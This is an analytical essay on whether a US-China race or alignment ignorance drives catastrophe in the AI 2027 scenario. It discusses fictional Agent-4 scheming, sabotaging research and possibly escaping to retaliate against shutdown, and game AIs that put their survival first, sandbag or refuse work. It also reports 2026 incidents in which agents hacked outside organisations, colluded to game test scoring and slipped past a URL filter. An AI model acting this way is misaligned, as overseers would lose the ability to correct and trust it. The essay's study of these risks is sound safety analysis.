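In 2017 China's government set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) treated such announcements as part of a real change in strategy, while warning about the dangers of race rhetoric. ÓhÉigeartaigh later called the race to superintelligence a fiction. Leadership in AI is a broader goal than superintelligence, and a government could pursue it mainly through robots and factories.

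Some Chinese companies are more explicit. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a starting point and superintelligence as the ultimate goal. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his company is aiming for AGI. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that an October 2025 NBC News report on Chinese discussion of superintelligence is evidence against their view. But a chief executive may talk about superintelligence to attract investors, so these statements are better evidence of the companies' ambitions than of the government's.

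Reported spending on AI is much higher in the United States than in China, but the figures are hard to compare. According to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. The investment figure evidently leaves out much of what large companies spend on their own datacentres, since Alibaba alone promised in February 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years, which is more than $12.4 billion a year. It also excludes direct government spending. Even so, it is difficult to see in these figures a Chinese effort on the scale of the American one.

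Chinese companies do work hard to stay close. Arbel and Tokson report that Anthropic found DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models. The companies were training their own models on the answers, a method called distillation. Graylin replies that most AI companies, including American ones, do this to each other. Distillation is a good way to catch up, but it becomes less useful near the front, where there is nobody better to copy. It is therefore stronger evidence that these companies could follow an American leader than that they could pass one.

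The Chinese government could also decide to race later. Graylin says the government can still direct private companies when it sees an important national interest, and that it recently pushed some leading companies to make their models work well on Chinese chips before release. China adds more electricity capacity each year than the rest of the world combined. A government can change its goals much faster than it can build power stations, so a country that builds them for its factories could later use them for a race.

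### How far behind China is

On Epoch AI's index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, with a range of four to 14 months. Graylin puts the gap at two to three months, down from an earlier 12 to 14, but he does not explain how he measures it.

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index puts the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, as The Next Web reported. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) describes the gap as largely closed. A small difference in scores can still correspond to a lead of many months. If two models both get nearly every question right, the test is a poor measure of which is better at harder work, such as research.

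Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been four months behind the best closed ones on average. This is not a measure of China's lag, because American companies also release open-weight models, and some Chinese companies keep their best models closed, as ByteDance does with Doubao. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. When the best one is, China's lag is at most the open-weight lag, but when the best one is American, China could be further behind. The four-month estimate also covers a different period from the estimate that China is seven months behind on average, so the difference between them does not show that China has caught up by three months.

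The estimated lag in months also depends on how it is calculated. Open models trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points. At the usual 14 points a year, the frontier would take almost seven months to gain that much, but the measured lag is only four months. The two figures can differ because records come in jumps. For example, an open model might match a closed model from four months ago just after a new closed model has moved well ahead of both.

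These differences matter for a pause, because a three-month pause would use up a two-month lead but not a seven-month one. *AI 2027* puts DeepCent about six months behind in mid-2026, close to Epoch's average, but DeepCent then narrows the gap through nationalisation and theft. Unless Graylin's estimate is right, the real China might therefore need a similar boost to become the rival that the argument requires.

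Theft is probably the more likely of the two. Arbel and Tokson think security at American AI companies is often too weak to stop skilled government hackers, and that racing weakens it further because companies rush. But a stolen model would not give China more computing power. Graylin puts Chinese chipmakers one to two generations behind, so China could catch up and then fall behind again as research became more automated.

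### When only one side thinks it is racing

Belief in a race can influence decisions before any race exists. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh distinguished the dangers of an actual race from those of believing in one, which can also encourage people to neglect safety. The belief that DeepCent is two months behind could influence OpenBrain's committee even if it were false.

Suppose the American government must decide whether to pause alone. It values carrying on at 60, whatever China does. Pausing is worth 80 if China is not racing, because the extra time makes the system safer, but only 10 if China is racing and overtakes. The government should pause only if it thinks the chance that China is racing is below about 29%. If officials put the chance at 40%, they will carry on even though they think China is probably not racing, and even if China has no interest in superintelligence.

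Many American officials sound fairly convinced that there is a race. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI, and the Trump administration called its AI plan "Winning the Race". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, speaking about military AI, said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". OpenBrain's committee in *AI 2027* reasons in much the same way. Detailed scenarios such as *AI 2027* may have helped to spread this reasoning, although their writers hoped for the opposite.

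Arbel and Tokson describe how believing there is a race can create one. One country speeds up because it fears falling behind. The other cannot tell whether this is defensive, so it speeds up too, and the first country takes that as proof that it was right to worry. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma. Rendall and colleagues likewise warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American account of a race takes hold. Graylin thinks export controls have already accelerated China's efforts to make its own chips, which may be a milder example of the same effect.

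Belief in a race is also useful to people who want to hurry for other reasons. A company that would rather not spend money on safety can say that China leaves it no choice, which Arbel and Tokson call a convenient alibi. Better information about China might not change such a company's behaviour much.

If American leaders in *AI 2027* were wrong to believe that China was racing, the United States could pause by itself and lose little, without needing a treaty. The main obstacle to avoiding the catastrophe would be their misjudgment, which better intelligence or direct talks might correct. But if China responded to American haste with an all-out effort of its own, a pause could then let it take the lead, even though the race had started by mistake.

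## Whether the obstacle is competitive pressure or technical ignorance

Even if China were far enough behind for the United States to pause safely, OpenBrain would need a reason to pause and something useful to do with the time. The two-actor argument depends on the assumptions that warning signs appear before people lose control and that extra time helps people act on them. In September 2027, OpenBrain's safety team has warning signs but can't tell what they mean. If the company carries on mainly because of that doubt, the catastrophe is largely a scientific failure that the rivalry with China makes worse but does not cause.

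### What OpenBrain's safety team knows

The noise test is the strongest evidence the researchers bring to the committee, because noise improves Agent-4's work on some alignment tasks but not on most other tasks. The researchers get this result partly by luck. In the AI Futures Project's account, Agent-4 expects such tests and tries to disguise the difference, but guesses wrong about which tasks the researchers will use for comparison.

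The probes are weaker evidence because OpenBrain can't rule out that every alarm so far has been false. AI companies in the story had already ignored lie detectors for their models because the detectors gave so many false alarms. The deliberately misaligned models show that training probably wouldn't have removed any hidden goals, but they don't show that Agent-4 has any.

The team can't look inside Agent-4 and see what its goals are. Tracing its circuits is too hard even for Agent-3. Staged tests help little because they are shorter and simpler than Agent-4's daily work, so Agent-4 recognises them and behaves well. Monitoring also has gaps. If OpenBrain spends 1% of its compute on a monitor that needs a tenth as much compute to run as Agent-4, it can check only about a tenth of Agent-4's thinking.

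As an invented example, suppose a committee member starts with a 20% chance that Agent-4 is scheming. She thinks the probes would raise alarms like these 90% of the time if it were scheming and 60% of the time if it were not. For the noise result, her figures are 60% and 20%. The probe alarms alone would raise her estimate to 27%, the noise result alone to 43%, and both together to 53% if they are independent. A colleague who reads the evidence the same way but starts at 5% would end at 19%. Agent-4's good record in staged tests hardly changes either estimate, since a scheming system would probably pass them too.

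These two people could disagree about a pause even if OpenBrain had no rival. The rivalry affects how likely they must think scheming is before they support one. If a pause seems worthwhile above a 15% chance of scheming, both vote for it. If the harm from losing to China raises that threshold to 40%, only the first does, and if it raises it to 60%, neither does.

Better science would make the threshold less important. Suppose OpenBrain had a test that a scheming system failed 95% of the time and an honest one only 1% of the time. If Agent-4 failed it, even the sceptical colleague's estimate of the probability that Agent-4 was scheming would rise from 19% to 96%. Both members would then probably want to stop using Agent-4, whether DeepCent was two months behind or twelve.

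OpenBrain's hurry causes some of its ignorance. The company had its AI reason in a form that people cannot read because this worked better. It also seems to devote only about 1% of its training compute to alignment, since the AI Futures Project suggests 40% "instead of 1%" as an improvement. But more spending alone would not have solved alignment. AI 2027 describes it as a young field without agreed methods, in which it has long been easy to find an expert who will call almost any idea safe, especially the expert's own.

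A real safety team might have less evidence than this. Kokotajlo and Lifland call it "very plausible" in a footnote that nobody would catch such scheming, and they add that Agent-4 might not need to sabotage much research to make its successor loyal to itself. Less sabotage would leave fewer traces. If there were none, the committee would have nothing to vote on, and the two-actor argument would fail because its premise about warning signs would be false.

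### How much a pause could achieve

In the AI Futures Project's slowdown ending, a few months of alignment work are enough partly because OpenBrain had done so little before. The first outside researchers increase the project's expertise fivefold and make groupthink less likely, and hundreds more arrive around the end of the year. Agent-4 has also been hiding discoveries that the researchers can find and understand.

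Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, thinks the slowdown ending is much too hopeful. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, where he speaks only for himself, he says it contains "wildly optimistic miracles" and calls the race ending the one realistic path.

One of Harms's reasons is that Agent-4 would act before the committee made its decision. It would have read AI 2027 and would know that a scandal over misalignment could get it shut down. He therefore expects it to escape from OpenBrain's datacentres and prepare to retaliate if anyone tried to switch it off. He thinks several countries would willingly host it in return for its help.

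He also expects the warnings to stay so ambiguous that powerful people learn to ignore them. The models will sometimes act wildly misaligned and sometimes be extremely cooperative. Leaders used to managing people will see something like a difficult employee and call for better oversight, when the problem requires "a fundamentally different kind of mind". In his experience, people's concern about misalignment depends very heavily on their prior beliefs, which is also why the two imaginary committee members disagree.

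Harms's colleagues Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put the pessimistic case more starkly in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would kill everyone, no matter who made it. On that view, a few months of extra work by a careful leader would make no difference.

The AI Futures Project considered an escape but thought Agent-4 would have more to lose from getting noticed than to gain from leaving, since OpenBrain was about to let it design its own successor. The group admits it could be wrong. If Harms is right about an escape, OpenBrain's vote comes too late, however good its alignment researchers are.

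Harms still thinks time has some value. He says researchers are already doing useful alignment work on existing models, and he thinks humanity would probably be safe if it reached 2050 without handing the planet over to AI. His disagreement with the AI Futures Project is partly about whether the work takes months or decades. If it takes decades, no likely American lead would be long enough. Harms thinks a global moratorium is the only pause likely to work, and that it would be extremely hard to get.

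Other people think the ordinary methods will be good enough. The AI Futures Project suspects that most people at the leading companies expect no need for a slowdown because they think the AIs will be aligned in the first place. People can hold this view and still expect fast progress. Sergey, in *LessDoom*, finds it very plausible that superhuman AI will arrive within a few years, but questions AI 2027's choice of two endings.

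In the scenario, OpenBrain follows a plan in April 2027 that Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, published in 2023. The company uses existing methods to align a model that can do alignment research, checks that the model is aligned, and then has it help align the next one. The plan sounds sensible because an AI that has good goals and works quickly could improve alignment methods as fast as other AIs improve capabilities, so OpenBrain would not need to pause if every step worked.

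In *AI 2027* the first step partly works. Agent-3 is not plotting against anyone, but it tries to produce work that looks good to OpenBrain, and that work is not always good. The check is inconclusive, but OpenBrain still uses Agent-3 to help align Agent-4.

The optimists may be right that real training will produce better goals than Agent-3's. The training in AI 2027 is one guess, and the AI Futures Project itself says researchers have no consensus on the subject. But the optimists' plan still needs the check. If the check is inconclusive, as it is in the scenario, the company must either stop until it has a better check or continue without knowing, and the rivalry again affects that choice.

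### From Agent-4 to Safer-4 in six months

The slowdown ending needs several technical successes in a row:

| Date in the story | Step | What has to go right | Readable reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | The team proves that Agent-4 is misaligned | Separated copies contradict each other, and a new lie detector works | Not needed, but people and weaker AIs must be able to read the copies' messages |
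| October to November 2027 | OpenBrain trains Safer-1 | Safer-1's written reasoning shows what it is really thinking | Essential |
| November 2027 to January 2028 | The team tries training methods until one produces Safer-2 | Some method gives the model the intended goals, and the team recognises it | Essential |
| January to February 2028 | OpenBrain trains Safer-3 | Safer-2 understands Safer-3 and reports honestly | People can no longer read it, but Safer-2 can |
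| February to April 2028 | Safer-3 designs Safer-4 | The safety case, which AIs mostly wrote, is sound | People depend on the earlier systems |

Half a year is very little time for this much work. The AI Futures Project says the work would take hundreds of top human researchers many years by themselves, but that AIs do all of the coding and most of the thinking. Safer-1 makes AI research about 20 times faster, so if alignment research speeds up as much, two months with Safer-1 equal a little over three years at the normal pace.

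Two months may be too optimistic an estimate of how long Safer-1 would take to find the right training method. AI 2027 says that Agent-3 is worse at alignment research than at making AI more capable, partly because alignment research is harder to train a model to do. If Safer-1 had the same weakness and sped up alignment research only fivefold, finding the method would take eight months. DeepCent catches up with OpenBrain after two months, so OpenBrain would be under severe pressure to accept an earlier, less certain answer.

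OpenBrain also depends on Agent-4, the system it distrusts. AI research moves so fast that people have little chance of keeping up unaided, so the company has Agent-4 help train Safer-1 and believes it can keep Agent-4 under control. As precautions, the team builds Safer-1 on the older Agent-2, removes the unreadable form of reasoning, and has other software reword Safer-1's thoughts to make hidden messages harder to pass on. On large tasks, one copy of Safer-1 makes the plan, another explains it, and a third carries it out.

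To find a training method that works, the team reads the reasoning of each model it trains. It also limits what each model knows about its own situation during parts of training, which makes the model less likely to fake good behaviour.

Harms approves of several of these measures but objects that the team is selecting hard for models that seem safe. He calls this a case of "The Most Forbidden Technique", safety researchers' name for training against the signal they use to detect misbehaviour. A model trained this way may learn to think acceptable-looking thoughts while keeping its old goals.

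How much this matters depends on how often a model with bad goals produces reasoning that looks fine. Suppose the team tries 20 methods and only one really works. If each of the other 19 has a 10% chance of producing a model whose reasoning looks fine anyway, about two of them will pass along with the one that works. A method that passes then has only about a one-in-three chance of being the one that works. If the 10% figure is 1% instead, that chance rises to about 84%.

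The team in the AI 2027 scenario has a partial answer, because it doesn't reward the model for writing nice thoughts. It instead chooses among a few dozen training methods, which puts much less pressure on the model's reasoning than correcting every bad thought would. Kokotajlo and Lifland suspect that AIs this capable will need stronger safeguards, and they expect researchers to have at least explored some by 2027.

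After Safer-2, people cannot check new systems on their own. Safer-3 has a more advanced design, much like Agent-4's, and the team relies on Safer-2 to understand it. A mistake in choosing Safer-2 would therefore carry over to every later system. Readable reasoning matters for only about three months of the story, but everything afterwards depends on what the researchers learn in those months.

There is now some evidence that AI can do part of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known faults to fix, including deception, flattery and giving in to prompts designed to get around a model's rules. The agents proposed training methods and data to improve several safety scores at once without making the model much less capable. Their best methods reduced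 the faults significantly, and the improvement carried over to a benchmark they had not worked on, to longer test conversations and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Giving the agents ideas from human researchers to start with did not improve the results.

This supports the AI Futures Project's assumption that AIs can do alignment research without much human guidance. It also supports the optimists, since it suggests companies could fix many familiar faults quickly and without a pause. But Chen and colleagues chose faults that public benchmarks already measure, so the agents could always see whether a change had helped. OpenBrain has no benchmark like this for hidden goals, since Agent-4 already passes its tests.

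### Whether people can still read the warnings

In 2025 researchers could often learn what a model was doing by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. The AI Futures Project cites a case in which OpenAI's models cheated on the tests that graded them during training. OpenAI caught them without pausing or interpreting any circuits, partly because the models had written "let's hack" in their reasoning. In mid-2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several of his colleagues co-wrote a paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to a 2026 Gizmodo article.

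The fragility was visible by September 2026, when OpenAI began releasing a new model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models", in a passage that The Stack quoted. Monitorability is how well a reader of a model's reasoning, usually another AI, can tell what the model is doing. Astra scored significantly lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most output lengths.

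According to Astra's system card, the evidence for this finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides its reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. These results show that Astra can sometimes get past a monitor when told to, which is less alarming than Agent-4's doing so for reasons of its own.

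OpenAI also thinks the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. If so, people could still hope to catch something like Agent-4, because sabotaging research for months and designing a disloyal successor would take a lot of reasoning. But a more capable model can usually do more before it has to write anything down, so with later systems the risk may extend to harder tasks.

The drop in monitorability also makes good behaviour harder to interpret. When a model breaks fewer rules and researchers can follow its reasoning, they have two reasons to trust it. When they can follow less of the reasoning, they have to rely more on the behaviour, which was not enough to settle the question about Agent-3. OpenAI's results don't suggest that Astra is hiding bad goals, but they do suggest that a company would find this harder to rule out than a year earlier.

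OpenAI published the results itself. The OpenAI safety overview describes keeping reasoning monitorable as a core goal of the company's research, and OpenAI said it had added extra monitoring for Astra's release. These measures may help people notice bad behaviour quickly, but in the slowdown ending, researchers also have to learn a model's goals from its reasoning.

Astra's design worries some safety researchers more than its test results do. Fortune (2026) reported that it uses a looped Transformer, a network that runs its internal vectors through the same layers several times before it writes the next word. This lets a model do more of its thinking without writing it down. Looping is a smaller step than OpenBrain takes with Agent-3, which also carries unreadable vectors forward as a kind of memory. The experts who spoke to Fortune feared that other companies would copy the technique and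 extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. They did not claim that the loops had necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

Kokotajlo made the same point to Pachocki, writing that "even if OpenAI doesn't go further", others might. He urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard. If only one company kept its models' reasoning readable, it might have to give up a more efficient design that its competitors used. Competition could therefore eliminate the readable reasoning that OpenBrain's researchers depend on in the slowdown ending, well before any company has a system like Agent-4 to investigate.

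## Whether leaders under competition stop when they see warning signs

The two-actor argument assumes that those in charge of the leading project would carry on despite clear warnings because they fear the rival. Nobody has yet faced the choice that OpenBrain's committee faces, so the evidence comes from two imperfect substitutes: tabletop exercises and the events of summer 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work after their AI agents broke into other organisations' computers.

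The real pauses show that companies sometimes stop despite competition. It is much less clear whether a company would stop in response to evidence like OpenBrain's, or stay stopped for as long as OpenBrain needed to.

### What the games leave to the players

A good test of the assumption would show many groups the same warning signs, tell half of them that a rival was two months behind, and compare how many groups in each half stopped. The designers of the main AI race games had other aims, such as giving officials practice at handling a crisis. The designers fix many of the conditions in advance, including the existence of a rival.

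The board game Intelligence Rising usually has four teams. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), they represent governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and larger groups can add Google or another company. A game takes four to five hours. Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, one of its creators, said they had tried hard to make a shorter version but it "just doesn't work", although an abridged game lasts about three hours. The creators also made an online version but find in-person games more instructive.

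Over four years, facilitators ran 43 games of Intelligence Rising, in which teams compete over AI, for a total of almost 200 hours. Every team has competitors, so the results can't show how much more cautious the same people would have been without any.

The AI Futures Project's exercises are closer to the two-actor argument, but they are not independent of *AI 2027*, since they helped shape the scenario and now follow its pace. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, by the AI researcher Steven Adler, describes a session with about a dozen people. One played the American President, another his chief of staff, and a third the whole AI safety community. Each half-hour round represented a few months.

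Adler played the AI and rolled dice to find out what it valued. The roll gave him an AI that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. Rolling dice makes the games less predictable for the players, but the share of games that end badly then depends partly on the odds the designers assign to each result. Suppose players lose control in 60% of games with a misaligned AI and in none of the others. Raising the chance of rolling a misaligned AI from 50% to 90% would increase the share of games that end in a takeover from 30% to 54%, even though the players are no more reckless.

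The choice of roles can affect the outcome even more than the dice. In the Plan A version of the game, the American government is much more worried about AI and more competent than the organisers expect the real one to be, and it leads an international agreement to pause for as long as possible. In one run, the pause worked and the humans won easily. In another version, Optimal China, the worried and competent government is China's, while everyone else behaves as the players expect them to in reality, and the AIs won easily.

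The two results suggest a cautious leader can achieve far more than a cautious follower. But Plan A can't show whether a real American government would choose to stop, because its organisers assume it would. In Optimal China, the players make that choice, but one game is very little evidence. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively, and the game started only about nine months before superintelligence, which gave China little time.

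The Americans' behavior in Optimal China also doesn't fit the two-actor argument very well. They were ahead and not very worried about an AI takeover, so China had nothing to offer them. Their position was much like that of the President in the race ending, who keeps going because he thinks he is winning. Indifference to the danger seems to have mattered more than fear of being overtaken.

The American companies in that game had no clear warning to ignore, either. The AI's goals included gaining power, but it kept to some ethical limits. The companies mainly tested for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided anyway, so they missed the problem. If real tests had the same gap, leaders willing to stop for a warning might never get one.

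In another of the group's games, the warning was false because the Western AI was aligned, though the other players did not know this. Whenever they tried to test its capabilities, it said it was deliberately underperforming, which they took as a sign of misalignment. The person playing the AI explained afterwards that it had been trying to ensure a smooth transition to a world with AGI. Shutting it down would have meant giving up a safe system, which is the mistake OpenBrain's executives fear making.

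AI research sometimes slows in these games for reasons the two-actor argument leaves out, even though no leader has decided to be careful. In one game, the Trump administration had taken over the leading company, and the American AI refused to do any more work on improving AI until people it trusted were in charge, though it was still willing to sabotage China's progress. In another, non-nuclear missile strikes on datacentres destroyed much of the world's computing power.

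The AIs in these games also influence the decision to stop. Once they are good enough, everyone in power needs AI advisers to keep up, and the AIs can exploit any disagreement between people. An AI might then talk a President out of a pause he wanted because he was worried about that same AI. This depends heavily on how persuasive the players allow an AI to be, and one person who has played the game doubts that real AIs will be as persuasive as the ones in it.

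### What advisers recommend when the President asks

RAND, an American non-profit that does research for policymakers, has run hundreds of simulations of crises caused by advanced AI, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*. The games last two hours, much less than Intelligence Rising, and need no preparation. Ten to sixteen people play the President's senior national security advisers. They receive news in two turns, discuss options drawn up by their imaginary staff, and recommend what the President should do.

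*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. The players learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party is starting a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within twelve months. In the next turn, a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold it considers AGI and asks the government for direct support.

Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or slow down China's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage in return for an understanding with China. Players often recommended more investment and looser energy regulation, and they suggested giving companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

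Two Moonshots therefore gives some support to the idea that fear of a rival makes people less cautious. This fear is not always decisive, since some players who had just heard about a huge Chinese programme still preferred an agreement. But the causation might be reversed. People who already dislike restrictions on AI may play down its dangers. If so, the news about China would have changed few minds. Predd and colleagues did not set out to separate these explanations.

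Players who expected the first country with AGI to gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, one fast enough to bypass the government's usual procedures. That would leave less time to examine a suspicious system. But the players also wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether such an advantage was real. Someone who thinks the advantage is real and also thinks the AI is dangerous is in the same position as OpenBrain's committee. The game doesn't quite put its players in that position, because they learn of a breakthrough at the American company but see no sign that its system is misaligned.

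In RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, the designers have decided that a dangerous AI has already escaped before anyone plays. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs. The players first hear about a huge cyberattack that the government can't trace. About a week later in the game, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents are responsible and are spreading through the world's computer networks. The game therefore shows how governments might respond to a disaster, but not whether a company would have stopped in time to prevent one.

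It does show why warnings can produce confused decisions. The players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. Many thought the government couldn't cope with such an attack and wished for a plan written in advance. If officials mistook an AI's attack for a Chinese one, a sign that AI had become dangerous would look like a reason to compete harder.

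### Anthropic's condition on pausing

A company's promises are better evidence of how it would behave than role-playing exercises in which outsiders act as its leaders. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company plans to manage the dangers of its models, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

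This policy, from a company known for its concern about safety, is very close to what the two-actor argument assumes about leaders. If a company stopped without a long lead, it might only let a less careful developer take first place. If a rival's model had the same faults as Anthropic's, a pause by Anthropic would delay the danger only until the rival caught up.

The condition removes the commitment in a close race, when companies are most tempted to take risks. If a significant lead means three months, no American company had one at the end of 2025, judging by the AI Futures Project's estimate of the gaps between them. If every company adopted the same condition, all of them could see the same alarming evidence and none would have promised to act on it, even if each would gladly stop along with the others.

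A company could make its promise to pause depend on what competitors do. For example, it could promise to pause whenever its main rivals made the same promise and let inspectors check it. Each could then stop without losing its place in the race. Transformer titled its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), but events later that year showed that a company may still pause without having promised to.

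### The incidents and pauses of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. It then moved to contain them.

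METR investigated independently and reported on 26 August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. This is alarming, but it is different from secretly working to take control of the company, as OpenBrain's researchers suspect Agent-4 of doing.

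On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models (Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one used only internally) had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package made by Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident.

Both companies then paused some of their work. Several of the pauses were in reinforcement learning, training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. The details come mainly from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and reports by the Press Trust of India and Reuters.

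| Company and date | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 7 August | Internal work on GPT-6 Astra that did not meet stricter controls | Until the work met the controls |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, described on 31 August | Outside cyber tests and some higher-risk training environments | Several weeks |
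| OpenAI, by 25 September | Other training and testing of its most capable models, and running them with tools | Until it is confident in additional safeguards |
| OpenAI, reported 28 September | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved |

The September pause was much broader than the earlier ones. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter on the internet addresses it could look up and asked an outside chatbot a question. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused the other work. The Associated Press instead connected the pause with incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. In both accounts, OpenAI stopped after its agents reached systems they were supposed to leave alone.

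Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

### How far these cases resemble OpenBrain's

These pauses are evidence against the view that a company in a close race will never stop. OpenAI had American competitors close behind it, and two weeks is about a quarter of a two-month lead. OpenAI also became more cautious as the incidents continued. Harms, the MIRI researcher who expects leaders to get used to ambiguous warnings and ignore them, might have predicted that it would become less cautious.

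But the incidents were much easier to interpret than the evidence against Agent-4, because people could tell that an AI had broken into another company without guessing at its hidden goals. Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack, so OpenAI would have had to explain itself even if its executives had no interest in safety. A company in that position also has legal and commercial reasons to stop. OpenBrain's evidence comes from noise tests and probes that harm nobody, and executives who doubt the results can keep them secret unless someone leaks them.

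GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest case to OpenBrain's in the kind of evidence involved, because OpenAI acted on its own tests without waiting for the model to hurt a customer. However, OpenAI shelved a public release, whereas OpenBrain's researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4 inside the company. A company that postpones a product can still use the model for research, and that use provides most of the advantage in a race to automate AI research. Postponing GPT-6.1 Astra would cost OpenAI sales but slow its research much less than giving up its best research system would.

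The broader September pause is closer to OpenBrain's case in scope, since it covered training and much of the models' internal use, but the evidence was different. OpenAI could see what its agent had done and which filter had failed, so it could hope to fix the filter, test the repair and resume. An investigation into whether a model is secretly disloyal has no such clear end point, and executives will accept a pause more readily if they can say what would end it.

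OpenAI's two-week pause in August was about a sixth as long as the three months that OpenBrain needs in the slowdown ending. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and began releasing Astra to a limited group of customers on 3 September. The incident on 20 September shows that a few weeks were not enough to keep all of the company's agents contained, though the safeguards that OpenAI added may have prevented worse incidents.

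A pause also gives up much more progress late in a fast takeoff. By pausing for two weeks, OpenBrain would lose three weeks of ordinary algorithmic progress in early 2026, but almost two years of it in September 2027. An executive who expected the winner to gain lasting power over everyone else would find that loss much harder to accept than anything OpenAI gave up in August. No company in 2026 had to pause while its leaders thought a rival was about to win permanently.

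Anthropic's conduct shows that a written policy may reveal little about whether a company will stop when it sees warning signs. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if it lacked a significant lead, but six months later it paused some tests and risky training environments anyway, though not the development of its next model. The policy and the pauses are consistent if the company is willing to give up a few weeks of one activity but not its place in the race.

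These cases are therefore consistent with the assumption that leaders would refuse a pause that would set them back when the evidence is uncertain. They do suggest that competition is less likely to become so intense that a company ignores its own AI attacking outsiders. This gives some reason for hope, because if misaligned systems tend to cause small, obvious incidents before they can hide their intentions, companies may get several chances to stop while the evidence is still clear. The record of 2026 is much less reassuring if the first serious sign is as subtle as the one from Agent-4.

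### Company leaders who want to slow down and a president who doesn't

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". He proposed that companies let independent evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in without waiting for anyone else.

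The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, posted "Dario is right". In *AI 2027*, worried researchers have to persuade reluctant executives, whereas in September 2026 some real executives were publicly asking for a slower race.

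They were more definite about letting in outside evaluators than about coordinating their pace, which makes sense if each fears being overtaken. A company can let in evaluators on its own without falling behind, but coordinating requires other companies to agree. Outside evaluators could help with a later decision to stop, because they would see the evidence and have less reason than the company's managers to explain it away. Whether they could act on it would depend on their powers. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's safety team also sees the evidence but cannot order a pause.

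A company also gives up little by publicly supporting a slower pace. Suppose it assigns a value of 50 to racing against rivals that also race, 70 to a joint slowdown, and 20 to slowing down alone. It can sincerely call for a joint slowdown and still race until it gets one. A company that assigns 90 to racing while its rivals slow down might make the same statement, hoping they believe it. Altman's and Amodei's words fit either set of values. Their pauses are somewhat better evidence of sincerity because pausing required them to give something up.

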